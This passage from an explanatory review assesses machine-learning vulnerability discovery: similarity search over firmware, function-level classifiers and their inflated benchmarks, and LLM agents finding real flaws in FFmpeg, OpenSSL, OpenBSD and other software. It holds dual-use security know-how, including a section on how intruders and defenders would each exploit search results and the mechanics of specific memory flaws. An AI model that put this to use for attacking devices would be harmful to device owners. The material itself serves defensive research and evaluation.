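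Shi and colleagues also looked at 44 functions that HermesSim missed but a model working on decompiled code found. Copied-in functions explained 20 of these misses, and heavily altered control flow explained 17. In the other seven, the function had nothing distinctive or closely resembled several others. HermesSim's graph leaves out the order of instructions where the compiler chose it arbitrarily, but it keeps the jumps, so a compiler that rearranges the jumps can still make HermesSim miss a match.

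Some tests avoid these difficulties. Marcelli and colleagues stopped the compiler from copying one function's code into another, so that both versions of a function would contain the same source code. Like Shi and colleagues, they also left out functions with fewer than five blocks, which removed 18.2 million of their 26.8 million functions. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well a search finds a flaw in a short function.

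### Results on firmware

*EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on five collections, one of them firmware. It reports that AUC was generally 10 to 20% lower on firmware than on ordinary open-source programs, but the models varied widely. When a query and its match differed only in optimisation level, Trex fell from 0.95 to 0.75, Gemini from 0.91 to 0.85, and HermesSim only from 1.00 to 0.99. FCatalog, which computes a fingerprint from the raw bytes without any training, reached 0.90 on firmware and beat every model except HermesSim, but it was helped by the fact that all the firmware was for ARM. On ordinary programs compiled for different processors, FCatalog scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

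It is unclear how much of the drop comes from firmware itself. Fan and colleagues compiled the images themselves from source code that chip makers supply, because they needed to know which functions matched. They also retrained most models for each collection, using 11,302 firmware functions and 1.25 million ordinary ones, so some models may have done worse on firmware because they had less training data. That difference cannot explain the whole drop, because they did not retrain Trex and its AUC fell as much as any other model's.

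Fu and colleagues compiled ten flawed OpenSSL functions and searched for copies in ten firmware images released by four manufacturers. The images contained 651,048 functions in total, and the researchers checked the top ten results by hand. The best of five systems, the Gemini variant, found 24 vulnerable copies, while the worst found four. Nobody knows how many copies the images contained, so recall can't be calculated. Fu and colleagues judged the accuracy of vulnerability search to be "still far from expectation".

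In a study by Shi and colleagues, three security experts spent more than 300 hours inspecting over 10,000 functions from 58 firmware images and identified 1,442 copies of 54 functions with known flaws. The whole collection contained 3,676,923 functions.

| Model | Precision, top 10 | Recall, top 10 | Precision, top 50 | Recall, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HermesSim | 71% | 45% | 37% | 79% |
| Graph matching network | 27% | 9% | 14% | 23% |

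Recall for the top ten understates how well the tools rank copies, because half of the flawed functions had 23 or more copies and ten results cannot include them all. However, the experts looked for copies only among functions with the right name and among each tool's first 100 results. They would have missed any nameless copy that every tool ranked lower than that, so the true recall is probably somewhat lower than the table shows.

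In the same study, HermesSim ranked the right function first in 81% of searches among 10,000 functions that the researchers had compiled themselves. Its designers had reported 44% on a similar test. Such a large gap is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how well the model works.

The largest study so far is *Understanding Binary Code Similarity for Real-World Vulnerability Detection*, by Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026). They collected about 60,000 firmware images from some 200 manufacturers and unpacked 46,802 of them, a much larger share than the quarter that Xu and colleagues could unpack in 2017. They then used HermesSim to search for 402 known flaws in nine widely used libraries. The version of the flawed function, its size, the range of code searched and the tools that built the firmware all affected the results, often substantially. Matching build conditions raised the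 mean reciprocal rank from 0.818 to 0.981.

A value of 0.981 means that a true copy almost always came first, whereas the graph embedding network never scored above 0.61 on Marcelli and colleagues' two routers. Guo and colleagues' labelling method probably helped raise their score. They used function names and version numbers stored in the files to decide which functions were vulnerable. About 97% of the binaries had lost at least some of their names, so the test covers only the minority of functions whose names survived, and those may be easier to find. The queries were all for ARM, although 45% of the images were for MIPS. A manufacturer can also install a fix without changing the library's version number, in which case the fixed function would be wrongly labelled vulnerable.

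### Copies that already have the fix

Finding every copy would still not show which devices are vulnerable, because a copy may already have the fix or may come from a version of the library older than the flaw. Shi and colleagues checked 500 copies that they had confirmed by hand, and only 280 (56%) were vulnerable.

Many fixes are as small as Heartbleed's. If a fix alters one block out of fifty, the sum of the block embeddings hardly changes. Training adds to the problem because it teaches the network to ignore differences caused by the compiler. Those differences may affect nearly every block, so a network that ignores them will easily miss an added check.

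A patch-presence test checks whether a copy found by the search contains the fix. Yang and colleagues' system, SBIND, includes one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing* (2026) presents this kind of test as a complement to similarity search, and *Locate, Then Reason* (2026) combines the two for binaries without function names.

If SBIND did as well on the 500 copies that Shi and colleagues checked as it did in its own evaluation, it would flag about 178 of the 280 vulnerable copies and 38 of the 220 others. The share of flagged copies with a real flaw would rise from 56% to about 82%, but the test would miss about 100 vulnerable copies. The two studies used different software, so this estimate is rough, but it does show that a patch-presence test can greatly shorten the list and still be unsafe as proof that a device has the fix.

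Similarity search is also poor at finding the same mistake in independently written code. Shi and colleagues examined 500 highly ranked functions that were not copies of the query, and only one had a similar flaw. In the EXHIB tests, HermesSim's AUC fell to 0.70 when the two functions were different people's solutions to the same programming-contest problem. One problem was to determine whether a train passes a certain station. One program moved the train along stop by stop, while the other compared the station numbers, and HermesSim gave the pair a very low score.

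### Small error rates in large collections

Suppose that 20 of the 651,048 functions in Fu and colleagues' firmware were flawed. The 20 is an invented figure, as are the error rates that follow. A model flags 95% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then finds 19 of the 20 flaws and raises about 6,510 false alarms, so the share of its alerts that are right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 20}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 651{,}028} \approx \frac{19}{6{,}529} \approx 0.3\% .$$

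Sound functions outnumber flawed ones by more than 30,000 to one, so an analyst would have to check about 340 alerts for each real flaw, even with a model that is excellent by the usual standard. The model's AUC is around 0.97 or more, about the figure reported for Gemini. For half of the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only one sound function in about 34,000.

The experts in Shi and colleagues' study checked roughly 33 functions an hour, and at that pace 6,530 alerts would take nearly 200 hours. They were mainly checking whether functions matched. Confirming that a copy is vulnerable takes longer, because the analyst has to work out from the patch where the flaw is and then find the same place in the machine code.

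Analysts usually start at the top of the ranking and read as far as they have time for. This works well if the real copies of the flaw have the highest scores, but scores aren't comparable between queries. For one OpenSSL flaw, the Gemini variant gave seven vulnerable copies scores between 0.80 and 0.93. For another, all ten of its top results scored above 0.9 and none was vulnerable. A cut-off low enough to catch all seven copies of the first flaw would also have let in all ten false alarms for the second.

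True copies also rank lower in larger collections. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 10,000 to 100,000, the graph matching network's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.55 to 0.39, while HermesSim's fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Whether good results among 10,000 functions carry over to firmware may therefore depend on the model.

A language model can do some of the checking. *Advancing Binary Code Similarity Detection via Context-Content Fusion and LLM Verification* describes a system that uses information about the surrounding code to narrow down HermesSim's candidates, then has DeepSeek-V3 examine the rest and explain its verdicts. The system reached 80.5% precision and 94.4% recall, compared with about 33% and 66% for HermesSim alone. The test, which used a large pool of functions compiled under varying settings, measured whether functions matched, so an analyst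 would still have to find out which copies had the fix.

### What attackers and defenders need from the results

An intruder who will accept any vulnerable device can stop searching after confirming one vulnerable copy. In Shi and colleagues' firmware, about seven of HermesSim's top ten results were copies of the flawed function. If 56% of those were vulnerable, as in the hand-checked sample, an intruder would find about four vulnerable copies by reading ten functions. The same ten results left out more than half of the copies, but that would matter little to this intruder.

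The missing copies matter a great deal to a manufacturer or national security agency that wants to warn every owner. Reading fifty results for each flaw instead of ten would raise the share of copies found from 45% to 79%, but about 32 of the fifty would be unrelated functions. For all 54 flaws, a defender would have to read 2,700 functions and would still miss about a fifth of the copies. The misses matter less to an intruder, who gets the same accuracy from the model but doesn't need to find every copy.

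This advantage shrinks when the intruder is after a particular victim. Someone trying to get into one hospital's network needs a flaw in that hospital's devices, and four vulnerable cameras elsewhere are no help. The search then covers few devices, and a missed copy of the flaw may have been the only way in.

False alarms also affect intruders and defenders differently. An intruder who acts on one wastes time on a device that doesn't have the flaw, and may attract attention. A defender can often respond to an unconfirmed alert with little effort, by asking the manufacturer or installing an update that was due anyway. A false all-clear is much worse for the defender, because the device stays vulnerable and nobody is looking at it any more, whereas an intruder with many possible targets loses only one.

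A manufacturer that has kept records of the libraries in its products can also look up which products contain the flawed version, without any similarity search. If the records are incomplete, it may still know which compiler and settings it used, and Guo and colleagues found that the search is much more accurate when the query is compiled with the same ones. Outsiders, including intruders and device owners, generally have to guess the compiler and settings.

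## Classifiers that try to flag unreported flaws

A vulnerability classifier takes a function or a whole program and returns a probability that the code is vulnerable, without comparing it to a known flaw. This is harder than similarity search, which can rely on two copies of a function sharing most of their instructions, because unrelated functions with the same kind of flaw may share only a missing check.

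### Devign and the change of task

Early graph classifiers worked on source code. For *Devign* (2019), Zhou, Siow and colleagues collected functions from four open-source C projects: the Linux kernel, FFmpeg, the emulator QEMU and the network analyser Wireshark. Each function's graph starts from its syntax tree, which splits each statement into its parts, and adds arrows for control flow, data flow and the order of the words. The network then passes information between neighbouring nodes for six rounds, much as Gemini does between basic blocks.

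Labeling the functions was much harder than for Gemini, because no tool can reliably determine whether a function is vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues used the projects' histories instead. They selected code changes whose descriptions contained security keywords, and four security researchers spent 600 hours deciding which changes had fixed a vulnerability. The team labeled the old version of every function altered by a fix as vulnerable, and functions altered by the other changes as safe.

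A flaw may involve only a few nodes out of hundreds, and their effect can be lost in a plain sum like Gemini's. Devign therefore passes the node embeddings through further layers that keep the strongest signals. When the graph included all types of arrow, accuracy was on average 3.2 percentage points higher with these layers than with a plain sum.

The training error also changes. Gemini's error depends on the similarity of two functions, while a classifier usually minimises the cross-entropy, which involves one function at a time:

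$$L = -\big(y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the function is vulnerable, and $y$ is 1 if its label is "vulnerable" and 0 if not. A vulnerable function with $p = 0.8$ adds 0.22 to the total error, and one with $p = 0.1$ adds 2.30.

Across the four projects, Devign classified 72% of functions correctly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.73. That is a modest improvement on the score of about 0.64 that a program would get by calling every function vulnerable, since 47% of the functions had that label. When Zhou and colleagues cut the vulnerable share to 10%, Devign's F1 fell to 0.27, while calling everything vulnerable would give 0.18. Devign still did better than three conventional analysis tools, the best of which scored 0.10. It also flagged about 74% of 112 functions from 40 recent CVEs, but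 all of those functions were vulnerable, so the test could not measure false alarms.

### Classifiers for machine code

Two papers from 2026 apply graph classifiers to compiled programs. *Deep Learning-based Binary Analysis for Vulnerability Detection in x86-64 Machine Code* (Petingola, 2026) compares a sequence model with a graph model. The sequence model looks for patterns among neighbouring instructions in each function. The graph model looks for these patterns within each basic block, passes information between connected blocks, and keeps the 10% of blocks with the highest learned scores. Both models then combine information from all the functions to produce a single classification for the whole program.

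The programs came from FormAI-v2, a collection of 331,000 C programs written by language models. A model checker, which explores a program's possible executions up to a limit, supplied the labels. Petingola chose equal numbers of vulnerable and safe programs for each type of flaw, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of flaw | Sequence model, accuracy | Graph model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
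| Use of a null (empty) pointer | 81.5% | 93.2% |
| Access outside an array | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Integer overflow | 73.3% | 83.9% |

The graph model was ahead by about 11 points each time. It also had extra layers and its own way of selecting blocks, so the control-flow graph may not explain the whole difference. Its accuracy on null pointers varied erratically with the number of graph layers, from 76% to 93%.

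The 86.6% for arrays is puzzling, because Petingola removed the constants from the instructions to keep the vocabulary small. The model can therefore detect that a program compares an index with a fixed limit, but not whether the limit is right. It may instead have learned which kinds of program tend to contain the error. That could work well on programs from the same nine language models and much less well on others. A model checker also reports some programming errors that an intruder could not use.

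*SEMA-GUARD* (2026) classifies single functions. Dursunoglu and Sulkalar used the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of synthetic programs published by NIST, where each case contains a deliberate flaw and a corrected version. They compiled the cases and made every instruction a node in the graph. Each node carries the instruction and some signs of its behaviour, such as stack changes, memory accesses and a rough trace of where input data goes. After two rounds of message passing, the network averages all the nodes and classifies the result.

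SEMA-GUARD reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the same kind of network without the behavioural signs. About 70% of the test functions were safe, so always answering "safe" would be right that often. The reported recall of 0.774 is the average of the recall for safe functions and the recall for vulnerable ones. By the paper's counts, the network caught 3,386 of 5,793 vulnerable functions, or 58%. It wrongly flagged 3.6% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would produce about 23,000 false alarms in the firmware that Fu and colleagues searched.

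A month later, *VulDec* (2026) instead used one language model to turn machine code back into C and another to classify the result. On test data where 3% of functions were vulnerable, its macro F1 was 0.61. If that figure averages the F1 for vulnerable functions with the F1 for safe ones, labeling every function safe would score 0.49.

### Why high scores can mislead

Synthetic flaws are often easier to spot than real ones. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) contrasts an example of each. In the synthetic one, a function moves a pointer along a string and then tries to free the memory from the new position, and the whole mistake fits in about ten lines. The real one comes from the Linux program that manages point-to-point connections. The code checks for an overflow, but an earlier line has already ruled out the condition being checked,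 so the check can never trigger. Spotting this flaw requires working out how the variables relate, which a model trained on the first kind of example is unlikely to learn.

Duplicates raise scores further, because a model can recognise test functions that were also in its training data. Many systems replace the names in code with placeholders, which makes some different functions identical. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 69% of the Juliet samples were duplicates after one such step. In their two collections of real code, duplicates rose from under 1% to between 9% and 26% after the same kinds of processing. SEMA-GUARD also standardises registers and groups constants into ranges, and its paper doesn't mention removing duplicates, so part of its 85.1% may come from recognising functions in its training data.

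In real collections, the training and test data can overlap. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in one popular collection, and 12.7% in another, BigVul, had exact copies in the training data. Dividing a collection at random can also put the corrected version of a function in the training data and the older, flawed version in the test data, so the classifier trains on a fix that would not be available for an undiscovered flaw.

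Many labels are wrong. Devign's labellers spent their 600 hours judging code changes, and a security fix often alters functions that were never flawed. If a fix gives a function an extra argument for the size of a buffer, every function that calls it has to change too, and all of them are labelled "vulnerable". Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of three collections and found that the label was right for 47% in Devign's, 39% in BigVul and 65% in DiverseVul. Ding and colleagues put Devign's figure at 24%, from a sample of 50. They did not count a function as vulnerable if the flaw was spread over several functions, which probably explains some of the difference.

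Even when the labels are correct, a function's own code may not show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function that divides by a number it receives from its caller. The program crashes if the number is zero, but every caller might check for zero first, and the function's code doesn't show whether they do. All 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample depended on outside code or conditions. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, they could also invent outside code or conditions that would make the function vulnerable.

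Yet classifiers had been scoring well on these collections. To find out why, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model on word counts alone, without the order or structure of the code. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published system scored 0.96. On Devign's data it scored 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the best system, but this is weaker evidence that word counts explain the high scores, because labelling every function vulnerable would give about 0.65. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48, so word counts cannot explain every result.

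Risse and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that these systems can identify vulnerabilities in single functions. That is fair for yes-or-no verdicts, but a classifier could still be useful for ranking, since a function that divides by an unchecked number is a sensible place for an analyst to look. Petingola's classifier avoids part of the problem by taking the whole program as input, but the analyst still has to find the flaw.

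### Scores on cleaner data

Chakraborty and colleagues tested four published systems on functions from the Chromium browser and the Debian version of Linux. Ding and colleagues later built PrimeVul, a collection of about 236,000 functions with stricter labels. Its training and test sets share no exact copies, and the test set consists of the newest code. The table gives F1 scores, with the first four rows from Chakraborty and colleagues and the last from Ding and colleagues.

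| System | Earlier test | New data, without retraining | New data, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convolutional network trained on Juliet | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| VulDeePecker, a sequence model | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SySeVR, a sequence model | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Devign | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| StarCoder2, a language model for code | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Some of the fall is due to the smaller share of vulnerable functions in the new data, which lowers F1 even if a model distinguishes vulnerable from safe functions equally well. Devign's row is also harder to interpret because its code was not public. Chakraborty and colleagues rebuilt it, and their version reached only 0.57 on the public part of Devign's own data. They also found that the systems' embeddings of vulnerable and safe functions overlapped heavily. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability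 Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports a similar overlap on another collection.

PrimeVul also includes a test that removes most of the shortcuts. It pairs each vulnerable function with its corrected version, which shares at least 80% of the text, and a model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. Random guessing succeeded on 23% of pairs, StarCoder2 on 2% and GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, on 13%. Ding and colleagues describe GPT-4's result as no better than guessing, which slightly understates its performance. GPT-4 usually gave both versions the same answer, which is enough to put its score below chance. When its answers differed, they were more often correct (13% of all pairs) than reversed (8%).

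Progress since then has been uneven. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested several methods based on language models, which got 8% to 11% of the pairs right. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) surveys results and reports that models without special training got at most about 22% right on any public set of pairs. It also lists a much higher result of 64% on PrimeVul from a group of cooperating AI agents that first worked out what the code was supposed to do. *Reva* (2026), which trains a small classifier on top of a recent open language model, reports about 66% accuracy on PrimeVul's paired functions. It scores each function separately, so guessing would give 50%.

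Several of these figures come from older models such as GPT-4o. The benchmark also gives models one function at a time, whereas frontier models have found flaws in real software by analyzing whole programs.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar software

For someone looking for unreported flaws, the most useful test of a classifier uses projects that were not in its training data. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*. Their classifier, VulGNN, is a graph network for source code with 1.1 million parameters (adjustable numbers), about a hundredth as many as the language models they compared it with. They trained it on DiverseVul and several older collections, and held out 95 projects for the test.

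| Model | F1, random division of the data | F1, unseen projects |
|---|---|---|
| VulGNN | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CodeT5 Small, the best language model | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| ReVeal, an earlier graph network | 0.30 | 0.09 |

On unseen projects, the scores of VulGNN and the language model differed by 0.01, which is too small to establish a winner, particularly as Farmer and colleagues did no statistical tests. The language models had between 60 and 220 million parameters, and their scores came from the earlier DiverseVul paper. The comparison shows that a small graph network can match small language models of that generation, but it isn't evidence about current frontier models.

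Farmer and colleagues also measured how much synthetic data helps. Trained only on the synthetic Juliet dataset, VulGNN classified 62% of real functions correctly. Adding about 42,000 real functions to the training data raised this to 90%, but labelling every function safe would have been correct about 92% of the time. F1 is therefore a better measure than accuracy here. It was 0.31 with those 42,000 functions and almost 0.40 with four times as much real code.

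On the unseen projects, 16% of the functions that VulGNN flagged were vulnerable, and it found 21% of all the vulnerable ones. Its error rates imply that about 3.7% of the test functions were labelled vulnerable. If the labels are right, someone who read 100 flagged functions would find about 16 vulnerable ones, compared with about four in 100 chosen at random. Most software has a much smaller share of vulnerable functions, so VulGNN would raise more false alarms there for each flaw it found.

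No comparable figure exists for compiled code. Petingola and Dursunoglu and Sulkalar each tested their classifiers only on the collection that supplied the training data, as *VulDec* did for its 0.61. An intruder who has only the firmware of an unfamiliar device therefore has little reason to trust such a classifier's ranking.

A manufacturer is in a better position because it has the source code and can ask the programmer who wrote a flagged function. Farmer and colleagues propose running VulGNN automatically whenever someone changes the code, and it is small enough for this. But at a recall of 21%, it would miss about four in five vulnerable functions, so a manufacturer could not treat an unflagged function as safe.

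## Large language models that find flaws

Large language models are the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If developers connect them to the right tools, these models can run a program to find out whether a suspected flaw is real and look up how the rest of the program uses the code, which a vulnerability classifier cannot do. In this arrangement, called an agent, the model chooses a command, receives the output and uses it to choose the next command. Since 2024, agents have found thousands of real flaws, but there is much less published evidence for binaries than for source code.

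### How an agent searches

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access, then gave the model a short request to find a vulnerability.

The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet may get a 5. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest rated, so that they don't all find the same flaw. Each agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it. It can add code that prints intermediate values or use a debugger, and repeat the test as often as necessary.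 It then either concludes that there is no flaw or writes a report with an input that triggers one. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on.

A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a collection of video software, is an example of what this kind of search can find. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The highest number the table can hold is 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mean "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit, so if a frame has enough slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it has set aside. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so normal use never triggers the error, and years of fuzzing had not found it either. The flaw is noticeable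 only when someone considers the table and the counter together, because each looks harmless alone. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical because they thought it would be hard to exploit.

They concentrated on memory errors like this one partly because a tool, AddressSanitizer, can confirm them by reporting invalid memory accesses while a program runs. With its help, the researchers had encountered no false alarms in FFmpeg, and all 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported in Firefox were real. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm automatically. If a website fails to check a user's password, for example, nothing crashes, and someone has to decide whether the behaviour is a mistake.

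OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a similar agent that explains each suspected flaw step by step, tries to trigger it in an isolated environment, and attaches a proposed patch for a person to review.

### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, was one of the first to find an unreported flaw in widely used software. It had found its first real flaw by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. Google called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found other types of flaw.

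In 2025 Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, despite years of earlier fuzzing and manual review. Techzine reports that Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to use a flaw in SQLite but could not identify it. The analysts had already narrowed the search, so this case is weaker evidence of what an agent can find without a lead.

Individual finds like these don't show how many flaws an agent misses. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides some evidence because the organisers knew where most of the flaws were. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final, in which seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching real open-source C and Java projects, without human help, for 63 flaws that the organisers had added. Most were new but modelled on old flaws, so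 the language models could not simply recall them from their training data.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also patched 43 of the planted flaws and found 18 that nobody had planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 86% includes every flaw found by at least one of the seven systems, so it overstates what a single system would find.

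Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of this work ordinary fuzzing could have done. They ran a standard fuzzer under good conditions, with 16 processor cores for each part of a program known to contain a flaw, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it.

| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 |
| Flaws the fuzzer could find | 30 | 4 |
| Further flaws the AI systems found | 8 | 14 |

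The fuzzer could find more than half of the flaws, so much of the headline result is due to an older technique that nearly all the teams also used. But the AI systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer could not find. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these discoveries to the language models. Some flaws could be reached only with an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random rarely produces a valid file of this kind, while a language model can work out the format from the code. In 15 of the 22 cases, though, the system was examining a recent change to the code rather than the whole program, which made the search much easier.

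The final scores are a weaker measure of how well the systems find flaws. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, mainly because its system kept running while its closest rivals' systems stopped partway through. Theori lost second place because of a penalty for inaccurate submissions.

The competition also provides rare figures on cost. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for 1.9 million queries to language models. DARPA's often-quoted figure of $152 is the average cost of one successful task, such as producing a patch or an input that triggers a flaw. The seven systems often found the same flaws, so the cost per distinct flaw was much higher. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, gives about $5,000 each, including the work on patches.

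Patches were less reliable than findings. Zhang and colleagues separately tested Claude Code, a general programming agent, using a 2025 model and giving it inputs that triggered each flaw. It produced a patch that passed all the automatic checks for 53 of the flaws, but human reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of those 53. For instance, when a program looped endlessly, the agent sometimes added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions instead of removing the cause.

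An AI system built by the company AISLE found all twelve of the previously unknown flaws announced in OpenSSL's January 2026 security release. OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed, is one of the most closely examined libraries in the world. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received CVE numbers for 2025. OpenSSL's developers confirmed and announced these flaws, which makes them better evidence than a company's count of its own findings.

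### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use the model to check their software. Carlini and colleagues had already run it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs found several dozen flaws for less than $20,000 in total, or a few hundred dollars each. One was a 27-year-old error in the code that handles internet connections, which would have let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but the researchers note that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

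By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic does not give that rate or say how many of the partners' ten thousand flaws had been fixed.

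The evidence is better for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for all its models. The table shows the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
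| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. In Farmer and colleagues' test of VulGNN, only 16% of the flagged functions were labelled vulnerable. Most of the difference is probably because an agent can test a guess and discard it if the program behaves correctly, while a classifier reports every function that scores above its threshold.

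But the 94% does not apply to all 37,966 candidates. The firms had not reviewed about 31,600 of them, and Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could hardly reach the faulty code. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings.

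Only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. Some maintainers had received their reports recently, and Anthropic may miss fixes that they release without an announcement. The number of patched flaws is still the most reliable figure in the table, because a maintainer judged each of those flaws worth fixing. None of the figures measures whether the patches reached the people who use the software.

Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, questioned the earlier stages in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He examined the records that Anthropic had published by September and found more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made him doubt the reported share of real flaws. This is only weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one. Garrity also gives a more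 direct example from curl, a program for transferring data. Its developers checked five Mythos findings and concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings from one project can't establish an error rate, but they show that results may differ a lot between projects.

The severity ratings look less reliable than the findings. In April, outside experts gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed that rating for 62%. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two classes and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know best how people use it. Counts of "high or critical" flaws based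 on the model's own ratings are therefore probably too high.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* criticises Anthropic for withholding details that others would need to check its results, and rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic keeps these details secret because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has published cryptographic fingerprints of many findings so that outsiders can later confirm it hasn't altered them. Other systems can find serious flaws too, as AISLE's did in OpenSSL before Mythos Preview was announced. AISLE's results don't show which model is better, because AISLE and Anthropic did not search the same code under the same conditions.

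### Newer results from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI turned Aardvark into Codex Security, a product that checks changes to a company's code. Over 30 days of a trial, it scanned more than 1.2 million changes and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, none of which should be read as confirmed flaws, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. OpenAI also reported that false alarms fell by more than half during the trial, according to it-daily, but it's unclear how common they still were because no starting rate is given. By June 2026, the product had scanned over 30 million changes, and human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes, according to SecurityWeek. Another 500,000 findings had been resolved automatically, which is much weaker confirmation.

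In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme for open-source projects, a security engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer receives it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of issues in its first five days and that projects accepted dozens of its patches. In October 2026 the programme announced a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found the flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, another company, Wiz, found it independently, and PHP's maintainers fixed it.

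OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its newest model for finding flaws, to approved customers on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Published accounts of its largest test, on the Linux kernel, differ. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) states that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws, which suggests they were already known, while Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) states that it helped to identify them. The figure is therefore poor evidence of new discoveries. Better evidence is that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's developer, Mozilla, rated as high in severity.

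After intruders stole a company's source code, Google's security company Mandiant used agents to learn which flaws the intruders could find in it. The agents found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. In ten months of use, the same tool had produced tens of thousands of findings, but only 12 had received CVE numbers and about a dozen more were in the process of disclosure. Flaws in a company's private code usually get no CVE number, so the low count does not mean that the other findings were false.

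### Programs without source code

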